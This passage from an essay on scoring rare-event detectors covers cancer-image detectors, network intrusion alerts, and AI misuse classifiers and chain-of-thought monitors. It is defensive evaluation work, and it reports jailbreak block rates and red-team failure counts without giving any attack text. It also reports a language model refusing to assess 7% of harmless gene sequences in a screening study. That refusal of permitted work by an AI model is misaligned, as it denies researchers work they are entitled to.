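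RARE26's *Task & Evaluation* also makes the familiar objection to accuracy, and it objects to AUROC because AUROC averages over thresholds that no clinic would use. In its example, 10 of 1,000 images show cancer. One detector catches nine of them and raises 90 false alarms, for a precision of 9.1%. Another catches nine and raises only 20, for a precision of 31%. Accuracy does separate the two detectors, at 90.9% and 97.9%, although the page claims it would not. But both score below the 99% of a detector that flags nothing.

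### From 0.320 to 0.035

The winning team, IMSY from the German Cancer Research Center, averaged the predictions of 40 networks. On the full test set, its AUROC was 0.920 and its precision at 90% recall was 0.320. At 100 to 1, its median precision was 0.035, and no team reached 0.04.

The change in the mix of images accounts for nearly all of that drop. On the full test set, 32 of every 100 alarms were correct and 68 were false. That set has 7.17 normal images per cancerous one, and raising the ratio to 100 multiplies it by 13.9. If the detector's error rates stay the same, the 68 false alarms become 948 for the same 32 correct ones, and precision is 32/980, or 0.033.

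This shortcut works for any change of prevalence. Precision divided by 1 minus precision gives the odds that an alarm is correct. Multiplying those odds by the ratio of the new odds of an abnormal input to the old odds gives the odds that an alarm is correct at the new prevalence. The result agrees with the earlier precision formula, which the design document also specifies.

At 90% recall, the detector catches 2,909 of the 3,232 cancerous images. A precision of 0.320 then implies that it also flags about 6,180 normal images, a false-positive rate of 26.7%.

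| IMSY's detector at 90% recall | Full test set | 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Youden's J | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Precision, calculated | 0.320 | 0.033 |
| Precision, reported | 0.320 | 0.035 |
| F1 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| MCC | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 73% |
| Accuracy if it never raised an alarm | 88% | 99% |

The small gap between 0.033 and 0.035 probably comes from the resampling, because each draw sets its threshold on only about 232 cancerous images.

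A precision of 0.035 means about 28 false alarms for each correct one. The detector still provides some information, because an alarm raises the probability of cancer in an image from 1% to about 3.5%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.14%.

The FPR also gives a better sense of the distance between teams. Jaspers and colleagues report that on the full test set IMSY's precision was 52% higher than the fifth-placed team's, which was 50% higher than the tenth's. At 90% recall, IMSY flagged about 27% of the normal images, the fifth team about 47% and the tenth about 77%, so the second gap was larger than the first. Flagging images at random would give an FPR of 90% at the same recall.

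Teams that checked precision on their own data could easily have been misled. The team AJLG_ETRI averaged a precision of 0.25 at 90% recall in cross-validation on the training images, where normal images outnumber cancerous ones by only 19 to 1. By the odds rule, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.06 at 100 to 1. The team's final score was below 0.04, so its error rates must also have been worse on the hidden images.

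The correction assumes that the hidden images resemble those a clinic would see, which the design document gives some reason to doubt. A test image counted as cancerous only if it showed a visible lesion and the tissue removed was cancerous or high-grade precancerous. It counted as normal only if it showed no visible lesion and every random biopsy was clear. An image with a suspicious but harmless lesion fits neither definition, and such images seem especially likely to cause false alarms, so the FPR in a clinic could be higher than 27%. IMSY's precision also depends on the ratio, and would fall to about 0.017 if only one image in 200 were cancerous.

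### One detector with an F1 of 0.71 and a precision of 0.089

SAINTS, a team from the University of York, held back a fifth of the training images to check its detector. On these images, the detector had an accuracy of 97.25%, precision of 0.778, recall of 0.656 and F1 of 0.712. Its precision at 90% recall was 0.089.

A fifth of the training set is 619 images, about 32 of them cancerous. These totals and the published scores are enough to work out the counts. The counts in the first column below reproduce all four ordinary scores. Those in the second are the closest fit to a precision of 0.089 at 90% recall.

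| SAINTS on its own validation images | Threshold behind the 97.25% | Threshold for 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cancerous images caught, of 32 | 21 | 29 |
| False alarms among 587 normal images | 6 | 297 |
| Accuracy | 97.3% | 51.5% |
| Precision | 0.778 | 0.089 |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| MCC | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Youden's J | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The conflict here comes mostly from the threshold. Loosening it lets the detector catch eight more cancerous images but adds 291 false alarms, about 36 for each additional cancerous image caught. Every score in the table, even J, is higher at the stricter threshold. But at that threshold the detector misses 11 of 32 cancerous images, which the organizers considered unacceptable for this task.

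Even the 97.25% is less impressive than it looks, since a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 94.8%. The 0.089 is imprecise because there were only 32 cancerous images, so the threshold for 90% recall depends on the scores of three or four of them.

### A different winner on AUPRC

The organizers also computed AUROC and AUPRC, though neither counted towards the ranking. The next table gives the share of the 1,000 resamples in which each team came first.

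| Score | Most often first | Second most often | Third most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 90% recall | IMSY, 60.0% | UT, 30.0% | Jmees-inc, 6.9% |
| AUROC | IMSY, 60.4% | UT, 33.5% | Jmees-inc, 3.1% |
| AUPRC | UT, 58.0% | MEDAI, 40.2% | agaldran, 1.4% |

UT, from the University of Tokyo, used a single network and had the highest median AUPRC, 0.532. IMSY ranked first on AUPRC in fewer than one resample in 200, but it had the highest AUPRC on the full test set, 0.822. Both comparisons used the same detectors and the same pool of images, so changing the share of cancerous images was enough to change which detector ranked first.

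Changing the ratio can't reverse a ranking by precision at a fixed recall, because whichever detector has the lower FPR at, say, 90% recall has the higher precision there at any ratio. AUPRC averages precision over many thresholds, and the ratio affects precision at some of them much more than at others. A detector that catches 60% of the cancerous images with an FPR of 1% has a precision of 0.89 on the full test set and 0.375 at 100 to 1. At the threshold with an FPR of 27%, precision at 100 to 1 is so low that it hardly contributes to the average. AUPRC at 100 to 1 therefore depends mainly on thresholds with very few false alarms, where UT's detector was presumably better than IMSY's.

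IMSY led UT by only about 17% on the official score. The 60% is also specific to a test with 232 cancerous images. Drawing as many cancerous images as the full set contains would probably separate the two teams more clearly. But the organizers resampled individual images, even though images of the same patient are likely to resemble each other, and they used the same normal images in every draw. Both choices make the ranking look more stable than it would be with new patients.

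### What the two areas average

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove a result that makes the two areas easy to compare. Take each cancerous image in turn and set the threshold t at its score. Let p be the prevalence and q(t) the share of all images above the threshold. Then

- AUROC = 1 − the average of FPR(t)
- AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × the average of FPR(t)/q(t)

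The second line is the average precision over those thresholds. Precision at 90% recall uses only the threshold that a tenth of the cancerous images score below.

IMSY's AUROC of 0.920 therefore means that the FPR averages 8% when the threshold is set at each cancerous image's score in turn. The FPR at 90% recall, which is what matters here, could be far from that average. A detector with an AUROC of 0.92 could score nine tenths of the cancerous images above every normal one and do badly on the rest, which would give it 100% precision at 90% recall. Another with the same AUROC could have an FPR close to zero at stricter thresholds but nearly 80% at 90% recall. With 100 normal images for each cancerous one, its precision at that recall would be about 1%.

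AUPRC emphasizes the opposite of what the organizers wanted. Nine tenths of its average comes from thresholds with recall below 90%, so UT's median AUPRC of 0.532 is compatible with a precision of only about 0.03 at 90% recall.

McDermott and colleagues make the difference precise by asking how much each area improves when a detector corrects one mistake. A mistake here is a normal image ranked immediately above a cancerous one, and correcting it means swapping the two. Take 10,000 images, 100 of them cancerous, and two such mistakes:

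- The top-ranked image is normal and the second is cancerous. Swapping them raises precision at that cancerous image from 1/2 to 1, which adds 0.005 to AUPRC.
- The 90th cancerous image is in 1,000th place, just below a normal one. Swapping them raises precision there from 90/1,000 to 90/999, which adds about 0.0000009 to AUPRC.

The first swap raises AUPRC over 5,000 times as much as the second, but each raises AUROC by about 0.000001. Only the second changes precision at 90% recall.

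### The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC

Many researchers believe that AUPRC is the better score when positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make this claim. Of these, 167 cite no source for it, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it.

Two papers support the claim. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, compared simulated classifiers that differed in performance on their highest-scoring inputs, and found that AUPRC could separate two such classifiers when AUROC could not. Sofaer, Hoeting and Jarnevich (2019), in *The area under the precision-recall curve as a performance metric*, give another reason, from models that predict where a rare species lives. Adding large areas far outside the species' range to a test raises AUROC, because the model correctly predicts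 absence there, but it doesn't raise AUPRC, which ignores true negatives.

That protection disappears if the evaluation fixes the ratio of normal to abnormal inputs, as RARE25 does. If the organizers had doubled the number of normal images by adding ones so easy that no detector flagged them, the FPR would have halved, and the precision at 100 normal images to 1 abnormal would have nearly doubled. So the corrected precision is reliable only if the sample of normal images is representative.

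McDermott and colleagues answer that rarity alone doesn't favor AUPRC, and that the choice depends on which mistakes do the most harm. They recommend AUPRC where false alarms are expensive and only the top-scoring inputs will get attention, such as choosing a few molecules for costly drug experiments. For early cancer screening they recommend AUROC, because AUPRC gives almost no weight to the low-scoring images that even a lenient threshold misses.

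They also warn that AUPRC can favor groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation of two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, repeatedly selecting changes that raised AUPRC mainly improved the detector's performance on the first group, and in one version its AUROC for the second group got worse. On four real datasets the effect was mixed, though it grew with the difference in prevalence between the groups.

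Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. In their simulations, AUPRC changed with prevalence but AUROC did not, as in the earlier example from Baygin and colleagues. Subtracting a random classifier's score from AUPRC, or dividing AUPRC by that score, did not remove the effect, because it depends on the shape of each classifier's curve.

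For people who care most about the top-scoring inputs, Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUROC, which covers only FPRs up to a limit such as 10%. This addresses the example from Saito and Rehmsmeier. But a 10% limit would not have suited RARE25, because it would have excluded the threshold the organizers were interested in. Even the winner needed an FPR of about 27% to reach the required recall.

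*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) likewise argues that AUPRC is lower than AUROC under imbalance because the two measure different things, and that imbalance should not be confused with the consequences of errors. Jaspers and colleagues cite McDermott's paper for the view that neither metric is generally better.

*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC on the older ground that a small FPR can hide many false alarms, but it rejects AUPRC as well. Its own score is the recall a detector can reach while keeping the share of alarms that are false within a set limit, which reverses the RARE25 approach.

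The disagreements would vanish for an ideal detector. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves that ranking inputs by how much likelier they are under the abnormal class than under the normal one gives the lowest possible FPR at every recall. This ranking also has the highest possible AUPRC. The choice of score matters for real detectors because they fall short of that ranking at different levels of recall.

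The RARE25 results support the advice to use AUROC for screening more than the habit of using AUPRC, since AUROC and the official score usually ranked the same team first. But AUROC weights all mistakes equally. If missed cancers matter most, mistakes among the low-scoring images should count for more, and a score taken at high recall does that directly. AUROC also did not show that the best detector would be wrong in 28 of 29 alarms.

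### What fixing recall settles

When detectors have the same recall on the same test set, they have the same number of hits and misses and can differ only in how many false alarms they raise. Accuracy, precision, F1, MCC and Youden's J all fall as false alarms rise, so they rank the detectors in the same order, unlike in the earlier cases.

UT's higher AUPRC suggests that it would have beaten IMSY at some lower recall. A clinic that could tolerate only nine false alarms per correct one would want to know which detector catches the most cancers within that limit. The organizers explain why recall should be high, but they don't derive the 90% figure from the harm of a missed cancer or the cost of an unnecessary biopsy.

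The ranking also doesn't show whether a precision of 0.035 is acceptable. Jaspers and colleagues warn that so many false alarms could erode doctors' trust and prolong the examination. How much depends on what doctors do after an alarm, since a second look at the screen takes seconds, but a biopsy takes longer and carries some risk.

A clinic would also have to set the threshold before knowing which images are cancerous, whereas the organizers used the test labels to set each detector's threshold at 90% recall. Calibration, which adjusts a detector's scores so that they can serve as probabilities, could help a clinic choose. But the contest score, precision at 90% recall, doesn't change if the adjustment keeps the final scores in the same order, and neither do AUROC and AUPRC. The team MEDAI reported its best AUROC and AUPRC after adding Platt calibration, which passes the scores of its single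 network through a smooth curve. Unless the curve reversed the order of the scores, the improvement must have come from something else, such as a different training run.

UT's results show how much a detector's performance can vary between datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.946 in cross-validation on the training images but fell to 0.771 on the organizers' development set. Its precision at 90% recall on that set was 0.011, barely above the 0.010 expected from random alarms. UT then finished second on the hidden test set. Part of this variation is probably noise, because at a ratio of 100 to 1, each draw from the development set combines 1,040 normal images with only about ten cancerous ones. But a threshold that gave 90% recall on the training images could have given a very different recall in another hospital.

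## Attack alarms on computer networks and language models

The RARE25 organizers fixed recall at 90% and accepted however many false alarms resulted. People who watch computer networks for attacks usually have to limit the number of alarms first, because a few analysts can investigate only so many a day.

### Twenty attack records in a million

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users and one security officer who also has other duties. Its computers log 1,000,000 records a day. Two intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records, or 0.002%, are abnormal.

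Suppose a detector flags all 20 attack records and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. It also flags about 10 of the 999,980 normal records, so about 67% of its alarms are correct. Axelsson thought a recall of 70% was more realistic. At that recall, the detector flags 14 attack records and the same 10 normal ones, so about 58% of its alarms are correct.

An FPR of 1 in 1,000 would look excellent in most of the earlier cases, but here it ruins the detector. Recall is 70% in every row of this table:

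| FPR | False alarms per day | Precision | F1 | MCC | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 58% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 12% | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.4% | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.699 |

J hardly changes, even though false alarms increase a hundredfold. Its insensitivity to prevalence helps when comparing detectors across test sets, but makes it nearly useless here. F1 and MCC both drop sharply, but only if they are computed at the site's real prevalence.

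Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of intrusion detectors. Several had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, so only between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been correct. A few came close to the target, though Axelsson doubted that results from simulated traffic would hold for real traffic.

### Budgets by number and by share

An alarm budget can limit the number of false alarms or their share of all alarms, and the two limits can lead to very different detectors. If the staff can handle B false alarms a day and N normal inputs arrive, the FPR can be at most B/N. If they will tolerate k false alarms for each correct one, the limit comes from the ratio of the two counts:

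FPR ≤ k·p·TPR / (1 − p).

With k = 1 and a rare positive class, the FPR can be at most about the prevalence times the recall. For Axelsson's site, that limit is 0.00002 × 0.7, or 1.4 in 100,000.

Axelsson shows how much the two limits can differ with an example in which the records are grouped into 100,000 events a day, two of them attacks. An officer with time to check 100 false alarms a day could accept an FPR of 1 in 1,000. But at most 2 of the 102 alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the officer to stop caring about alarms long before the share of false ones got that high. On this view, the share of false alarms matters more than their number, because people learn to ignore a device that is usually wrong even when they have time to check it.

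In power stations, paper mills and ships, operators seemed to lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings were false, but as of 2000 nobody had tested this in network security. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a 2012 experiment in which Dutt and colleagues trained two groups of people on simulated alarms, 52% of them real for one group and 12% for the other. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group trained on mostly false alarms caught fewer of the real ones and wrongly accepted more of the false ones. A detector's precision therefore probably affects the recall of the people who review its alarms, and a score computed only from the detector's labels would not measure that effect.

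The standard list of mistakes in security research, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) by Arp and colleagues, separates two errors that are easy to confuse. The first is to describe a detector with an unsuitable score, such as one that ignores the need for a low FPR. The second is to report suitable numbers but misread them by forgetting how rare attacks are. For example, a paper makes the second error if it reports a recall of 99% and an FPR of 1% and then concludes that an alarm is 99% likely to be right. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), Arp and colleagues also demonstrated that the ten pitfalls on their list are prevalent in published work.

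### How many alerts analysts face

Axelsson's numbers were assumptions. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million real network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at a US supercomputing centre. The centre's nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, although from 2020 a router handled some automatically. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected with successful attacks.

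The 0.01% precision depends heavily on what counts as a positive. At least 27% of the alerts came from attack attempts that failed. Another 49% were what Yang and colleagues call benign triggers, where the rule fired correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as an old system that needs outdated software. If failed attempts count as correct alarms, precision rises from 0.01% to at least 27% without any change to the detector.

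The results also depend on whether one counts alerts or attacks. One successful attack in November 2021 set off about 1,100 alerts. Counting alerts turns that attack into about 1,100 true positives, while an attack that sets off no alerts isn't counted. When attacks are counted instead, the network alerts caught 7 of the 11 that succeeded in those four years, a recall of 64%. With so few attacks, the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 85%. Yang and colleagues therefore worry about misses as well as false alarms, which is a useful corrective to Axelsson's emphasis on false alarms.

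Surveys of security teams report smaller but still unmanageable loads. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) summarizes a Ponemon Institute survey, paid for by a security software vendor, in which the average organization had 4,330 alerts a day, seven people to handle them, and time to investigate 37%. Another vendor's survey, reported by Techzine, found 2,992 alerts a day in 2025, down from 3,832 in 2024, with 63% left unaddressed. Both vendors sell a remedy, so the exact figures deserve some suspicion. By the first survey's figures, a team investigates about 1,600 alerts a day, which allows roughly two minutes for each if all seven people work eight hours.

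An attack is still missed if nobody opens its alert. If analysts opened a random 37% of their alerts, a detector with 90% recall would lead them to only 33% of the attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) therefore tracks the share of alerts that receive no decision alongside the false positive rate, and still counts Axelsson's base-rate problem among the main causes of alert fatigue.

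Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, give every alert a risk score, so that analysts can work down a ranked list until their time runs out instead of using a fixed threshold. The score rises, for example, when several different detection rules fire on the same machine within an hour. Across eight sets of alerts, the combined risk score had a mean AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by each rule's preset severity level.

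Uetz and colleagues chose AUROC because security teams differ in size, and it doesn't favour any particular point on the list. But a given team does have a particular point. At an AUROC of 0.92 and the supercomputing centre's quietest rate of 24,000 alerts a day, about 1,900 false alerts (8%) would rank ahead of an average true one, more than the average team in the Ponemon survey investigates in a day. (The analysts need to find only one alert from each attack, which helps when an attack sets off many.)

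Attacks are also much more common in the eight sets than on a real network, with between 1% and 98% of alerts true. In one set, a single tool on 44 company servers raised 15,060 alerts in under six days, and 12% were true because the researchers had staged an attack. They left out another set, in which only 2 of 130,000 alerts came from the attack, because the scores would have been too unstable. That was statistically sensible, but it removed the set with the most realistic proportion of true alerts.

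### Refusals by Anthropic's classifiers

Companies that offer language models screen their traffic in much the same way. A classifier checks a user's request, the model's answer, or both, and blocks the exchange if it looks harmful. A false alarm usually blocks a legitimate answer, so the acceptable false alarm rate depends on users' patience rather than analysts' time.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first published system of this kind, which used classifiers trained to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The prototype raised far too many false alarms, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version with rules of the same scope refused about 1.74%.

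They tested a further version, limited to chemical weapons, on 5,681 jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) of kinds left out of the classifiers' training. The model with classifiers blocked 95% of them and the model alone blocked 14%, so the classifiers stopped about 94% of the attempts that the model alone would have let through. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is a net increase of about 19 refusals, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

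Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. They emphasize a fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% of production traffic, but the 0.38% belongs to the chemical-weapons version, with different rules and thresholds. Their own comparison of four systems gives a smaller improvement:

| System | Traffic refused | Refusals per million queries | Serious failures found by hired testers |
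|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 730 | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 0.038% | 380 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages, cheap classifier first | 0.036% | 360 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Production version | 0.050% | 500 | 1 in 198,000 |

The production version refuses about a third less often than the earlier design, but somewhat more often than the two systems in between. Its big advantage is that it needs only about an eighth of the computation of the two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues also call it the most robust of the four because its testers found the fewest serious failures per query, but the counts are too small to establish that. At the earlier design's failure rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The testers' questions and rewards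 also changed between systems.

The failure rate isn't a false-negative rate either. Its denominator is every query the testers sent, including those that were harmless or went nowhere.

A refusal rate counts both correct and incorrect alarms, so it approximates the FPR only if harmful queries are very rare, which they probably are. If one query in 100,000 were harmful and the classifiers caught 95% of those, only about 10 of the 500 refusals per million queries would be correct, a precision of 2%. Axelsson would have called such a detector unusable. But a service that refuses automatically would needlessly refuse only about one query in 2,000, which the company may well consider acceptable in order to block harmful queries.

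The production version also works within a second budget. Its first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the language model as the model runs. The probe flags about 5.5% of traffic, or 55,000 queries per million, and passes them to a larger classifier. An FPR of 5% would be intolerable for refusals, but it does little harm when a flag only triggers some extra computation.

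### The same probe on different harmless traffic

Google DeepMind built similar probes for its Gemini models, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report error rates separately for each kind of test data. They chose thresholds on other data, then compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they asked to do the same job at more than 10,000 times the cost. These are the results for the probe they selected:

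| Test data | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| FPR, very long coding prompts | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| FPR, harmless security questions | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| FPR, harmless security conversations | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| FNR, short harmful prompts | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| FNR, very long harmful prompts | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| FNR, harmful conversations | 26.25% | 13.51% |

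On short prompts, the probe and Flash miss exactly the same share of harmful requests, but which has the lower FPR depends on the type of prompt. On a million ordinary coding prompts a day, the probe would raise about 7,000 false alarms and Flash about 3,000. On a million harmless security questions, the probe would raise about 67,000 and Flash about 141,000.

Real harmless traffic mixes ordinary prompts with security questions. If security questions make up a share s of it, each detector's overall FPR is (1 − s) times its rate on ordinary prompts plus s times its rate on security questions. The two detectors' overall FPRs are equal at s = 5%. Flash raises fewer false alarms below that share, and the probe raises fewer above it. Developers of a general coding assistant and of a tool for security professionals could therefore choose different detectors from the same table. The 5% figure is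 approximate because the published rates appear to be based on about 149 security questions, with 10 false alarms for the probe and 21 for Flash.

Kramár and colleagues combine the error rates into one weighted error, in which a percentage point of FPR on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a point of FNR and 25 times as much as a point of FPR on security questions. Flash has a lower weighted error than the probe, at 2.04% against 2.64%. The weights are explicit, so a company with different traffic can replace them. Sending the probe's uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars are wide.

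### Public benchmarks for guard models

Outside the large companies, developers usually compare ready-made classifiers, called guard models, on public collections of harmful and harmless text. The main score is typically F1, with harmful text as the positive class. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which tested 19 guard models, also reports recall and FPR, because a model that flags aggressively will refuse too much.

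Evaluations need the FPR because harmful text is often common in these collections. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a guard model with a precision of 99.03%, a recall of 96.70%, an F1 of 97.85% and an FPR of 9.05% on the same test. By the prevalence formula used on the image monitors, these figures imply that about 90% of the test set is harmful. Flagging every input would then have scored an F1 of about 95%.

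If the error rates stayed the same and 1% of the traffic were harmful, precision would fall to about 10% and F1 to 0.18. On a separate test for excessive refusals, the same model had both a lower F1 (95.26%) and a lower false-positive rate (4.00%), so even a single model can have a higher false-positive rate on the test where its F1 is higher.

The two scores also rank different models differently. *Exstill* (2026) compares guard models on 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks. Its developers tested their own model, Polyglot-DC2-Guard, against others:

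| Guard model | English F1 compared with Polyglot-DC2-Guard | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | Within a point | Between 20% and 29% |
| Polyglot-DC2-Guard | – | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13 to 15 points lower | 6.8% |

Llama Guard 4 has a clearly lower F1 score than the other two but the fewest false alarms. A buyer who looked only at F1 could also think the other two perform equally well, although one flags more than twice as many harmless items as the other.

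The models' ranking on real traffic would depend on their recall (TPR). When the fraction p of prompts that are harmful is very small, precision is close to p·TPR/FPR and F1 is about twice that, so the model with the highest ratio of recall to FPR ranks first on both. Llama Guard 4 would overtake Polyglot-DC2-Guard if its recall were more than 69% of Polyglot-DC2-Guard's, which is the ratio of their FPRs (6.8/9.8). It might still miss more harmful prompts, in which case a company that cared mainly about catching them would be right to prefer Polyglot-DC2-Guard.

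The F1 scores in *Exstill* also favor models that can answer "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe, because the comparison counts that answer as whichever of the two gives the better F1 on each benchmark. A company has to choose one reading before it sees the labels. All three false-alarm rates are many times higher than the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's production system refuses, probably in part because benchmark authors tend to include harmless items that look harmful.

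### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Anthropic's researchers avoid F1 by first setting an acceptable false positive rate. Sharma and colleagues searched for the thresholds that gave the highest recall while keeping this rate within limits on three kinds of harmless prompts. Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier they compared to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how many harmful answers it missed. Their best probe let harmful answers through in about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 red-team exchanges.

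This reverses the RARE25 score by fixing the FPR instead of recall. Detectors with the same FPR on the same test set can differ only in how many attacks they miss, so the usual scores again rank them in the same order. The FPR can also be set from the number of false alarms a service will accept. A service that gets a million harmless queries a day and will accept 500 needless refusals should compare detectors at an FPR of 0.05%.

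Fixing the FPR on one collection of harmless inputs does not fix it on others. Cunningham and colleagues note that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the larger classifiers did, although all of them had the same refusal rate on WildChat. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons classifiers raised the FPR more on chemistry-related questions than on production traffic. If only a small share of users ask about chemistry, such refusals add little to the total of 0.38 points, although a working chemist would encounter them more often.

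When a language model does the screening, researchers also have to decide how to count its refusals. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening genetic designs for hazards, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to assess 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless sequences. The choice between excluding refusals and counting them as alarms can change recall by a factor of ten. Neither convention is obviously wrong, but a recall figure means little unless researchers say which one they used.

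### Recall times specificity

Some monitors check the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers for signs that something improper influenced the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) scores such monitoring with g-mean², a measure it credits to Guan and colleagues (2025). In its simplest form, g-mean² is recall multiplied by specificity (the true-negative rate), which is the square of the geometric mean that Dang and colleagues used to set thresholds for image monitors.

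A monitor that always raises an alarm scores 0, as does one that never does. Multiplying out the product shows its relation to a more familiar score:

TPR·(1 − FPR) = J + FPR·FNR.

When either error rate is small, g-mean² nearly equals Youden's J. Detector C from the invented example scores 0.929 on g-mean² and 0.928 on J. A monitor that raises alarms by coin toss scores 0 on J but 0.25 on g-mean², so a g-mean² of 0.25 is no evidence that a monitor works.

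In Axelsson's example, this score would respond as little as J does to the hundredfold rise in false alarms. That is reasonable in an experiment that tests whether a model's reasoning reveals an influence at all, but it would be a serious defect in a score for a monitor of millions of ordinary conversations.

The full version has a further problem because nobody knows which answers are the positives. Researchers add a cue to a question, such as a hint towards a particular answer, and the monitor must detect whether the cue influenced the model. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the cue and 20% without it. Then at least two thirds of the hinted answers given with the cue, (60 − 20)/60, must be due to it. But the model might have given any single one of those answers without the cue.

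*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets out the solution, a formula whose recall term is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags, divided by those two thirds and capped at 1. A monitor that flags half of the hinted answers gets 0.5/0.667, or 0.75. The formula multiplies this term by the geometric mean of two true-negative rates, one for questions without the hint and one for questions where the model didn't follow it.

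The 0.75 is correct only if every flag landed on an answer the cue caused. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proves that the term is an upper bound on the true recall, and that the uncertainty can remain even with unlimited data. In the example, suppose the cue caused exactly two thirds of the answers. The monitor could have wrongly flagged all of the other third and correctly flagged only a sixth of the total, for a true recall of 0.25. *Learning to Be Monitored* proposes a second version of the score that uses the lower bound, so that readers can check whether an apparent improvement holds under the lower bound too.

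Because g-mean² multiplies recall by the true-negative rate, it can also hide which of the two has changed. In *Value Leakage* (2026), both true-negative rates were close to 1 for every model tested, so the differences in g-mean² came almost entirely from recall. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), making a cue explicit instead of implicit raised the monitor's recall by 11 percentage points in one setting, but g-mean² barely changed (0.486 and 0.496) because more false alarms offset the gain. In another setting, the model followed the explicit cue about 99% of the time, which left only 15 negatives for estimating the true-negative rate. With no negatives, the rate would be 0/0, which *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* counts as 1.

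## What the cases have in common and how to choose

The same metrics appear in all five cases, although the cases differ in almost everything that should determine how a team scores a monitor.

| Case | How common abnormal inputs are | What a miss can cost | Who deals with a false alarm | Can the threshold move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's tornado forecasts | 1.8% of forecasts | People in the path get no warning | The public | No, the forecasts were yes or no |
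| Software defect predictors | Median about 13.5% of modules | A bug reaches users | Testers | Usually |
| Image-classifier monitors | 20% of runway images, often far more in other tests | A car or drone acts on a wrong label | The machine, which may brake or open a parachute | Usually |
| Cancer detectors | About 1% in a clinic, 12% in the test set | A cancer goes untreated | The doctor and the patient | Yes |
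| Attack and misuse detectors | 0.002% of Axelsson's records | An intrusion or a dangerous answer gets through | Analysts, or users whose requests are refused | Yes, for classifiers |

Prevalence varies across the cases by a factor of at least 10,000. The harm done by a false alarm varies just as much. A 5% false-positive rate is tolerable when flagged inputs go to a second classifier, but too high when each alarm makes a drone drop by parachute. Very few of the studies quantify the harm of a miss, but every score that combines misses and false alarms implies a value for it that can be calculated.

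### The implied price of a miss

The weight of a miss under a given score is the number of extra false alarms that would cancel the improvement from catching one more abnormal input.

For accuracy, one false alarm cancels the gain from one catch, because each changes the number of correct labels by one. For Youden's J, a catch adds 1/P and a false alarm subtracts 1/N, where P and N are the numbers of abnormal and normal inputs, so it takes N/P false alarms to cancel one catch. This ratio equals (1 − p)/p, where p is the prevalence of abnormal inputs, and is 99 at a prevalence of 1%.

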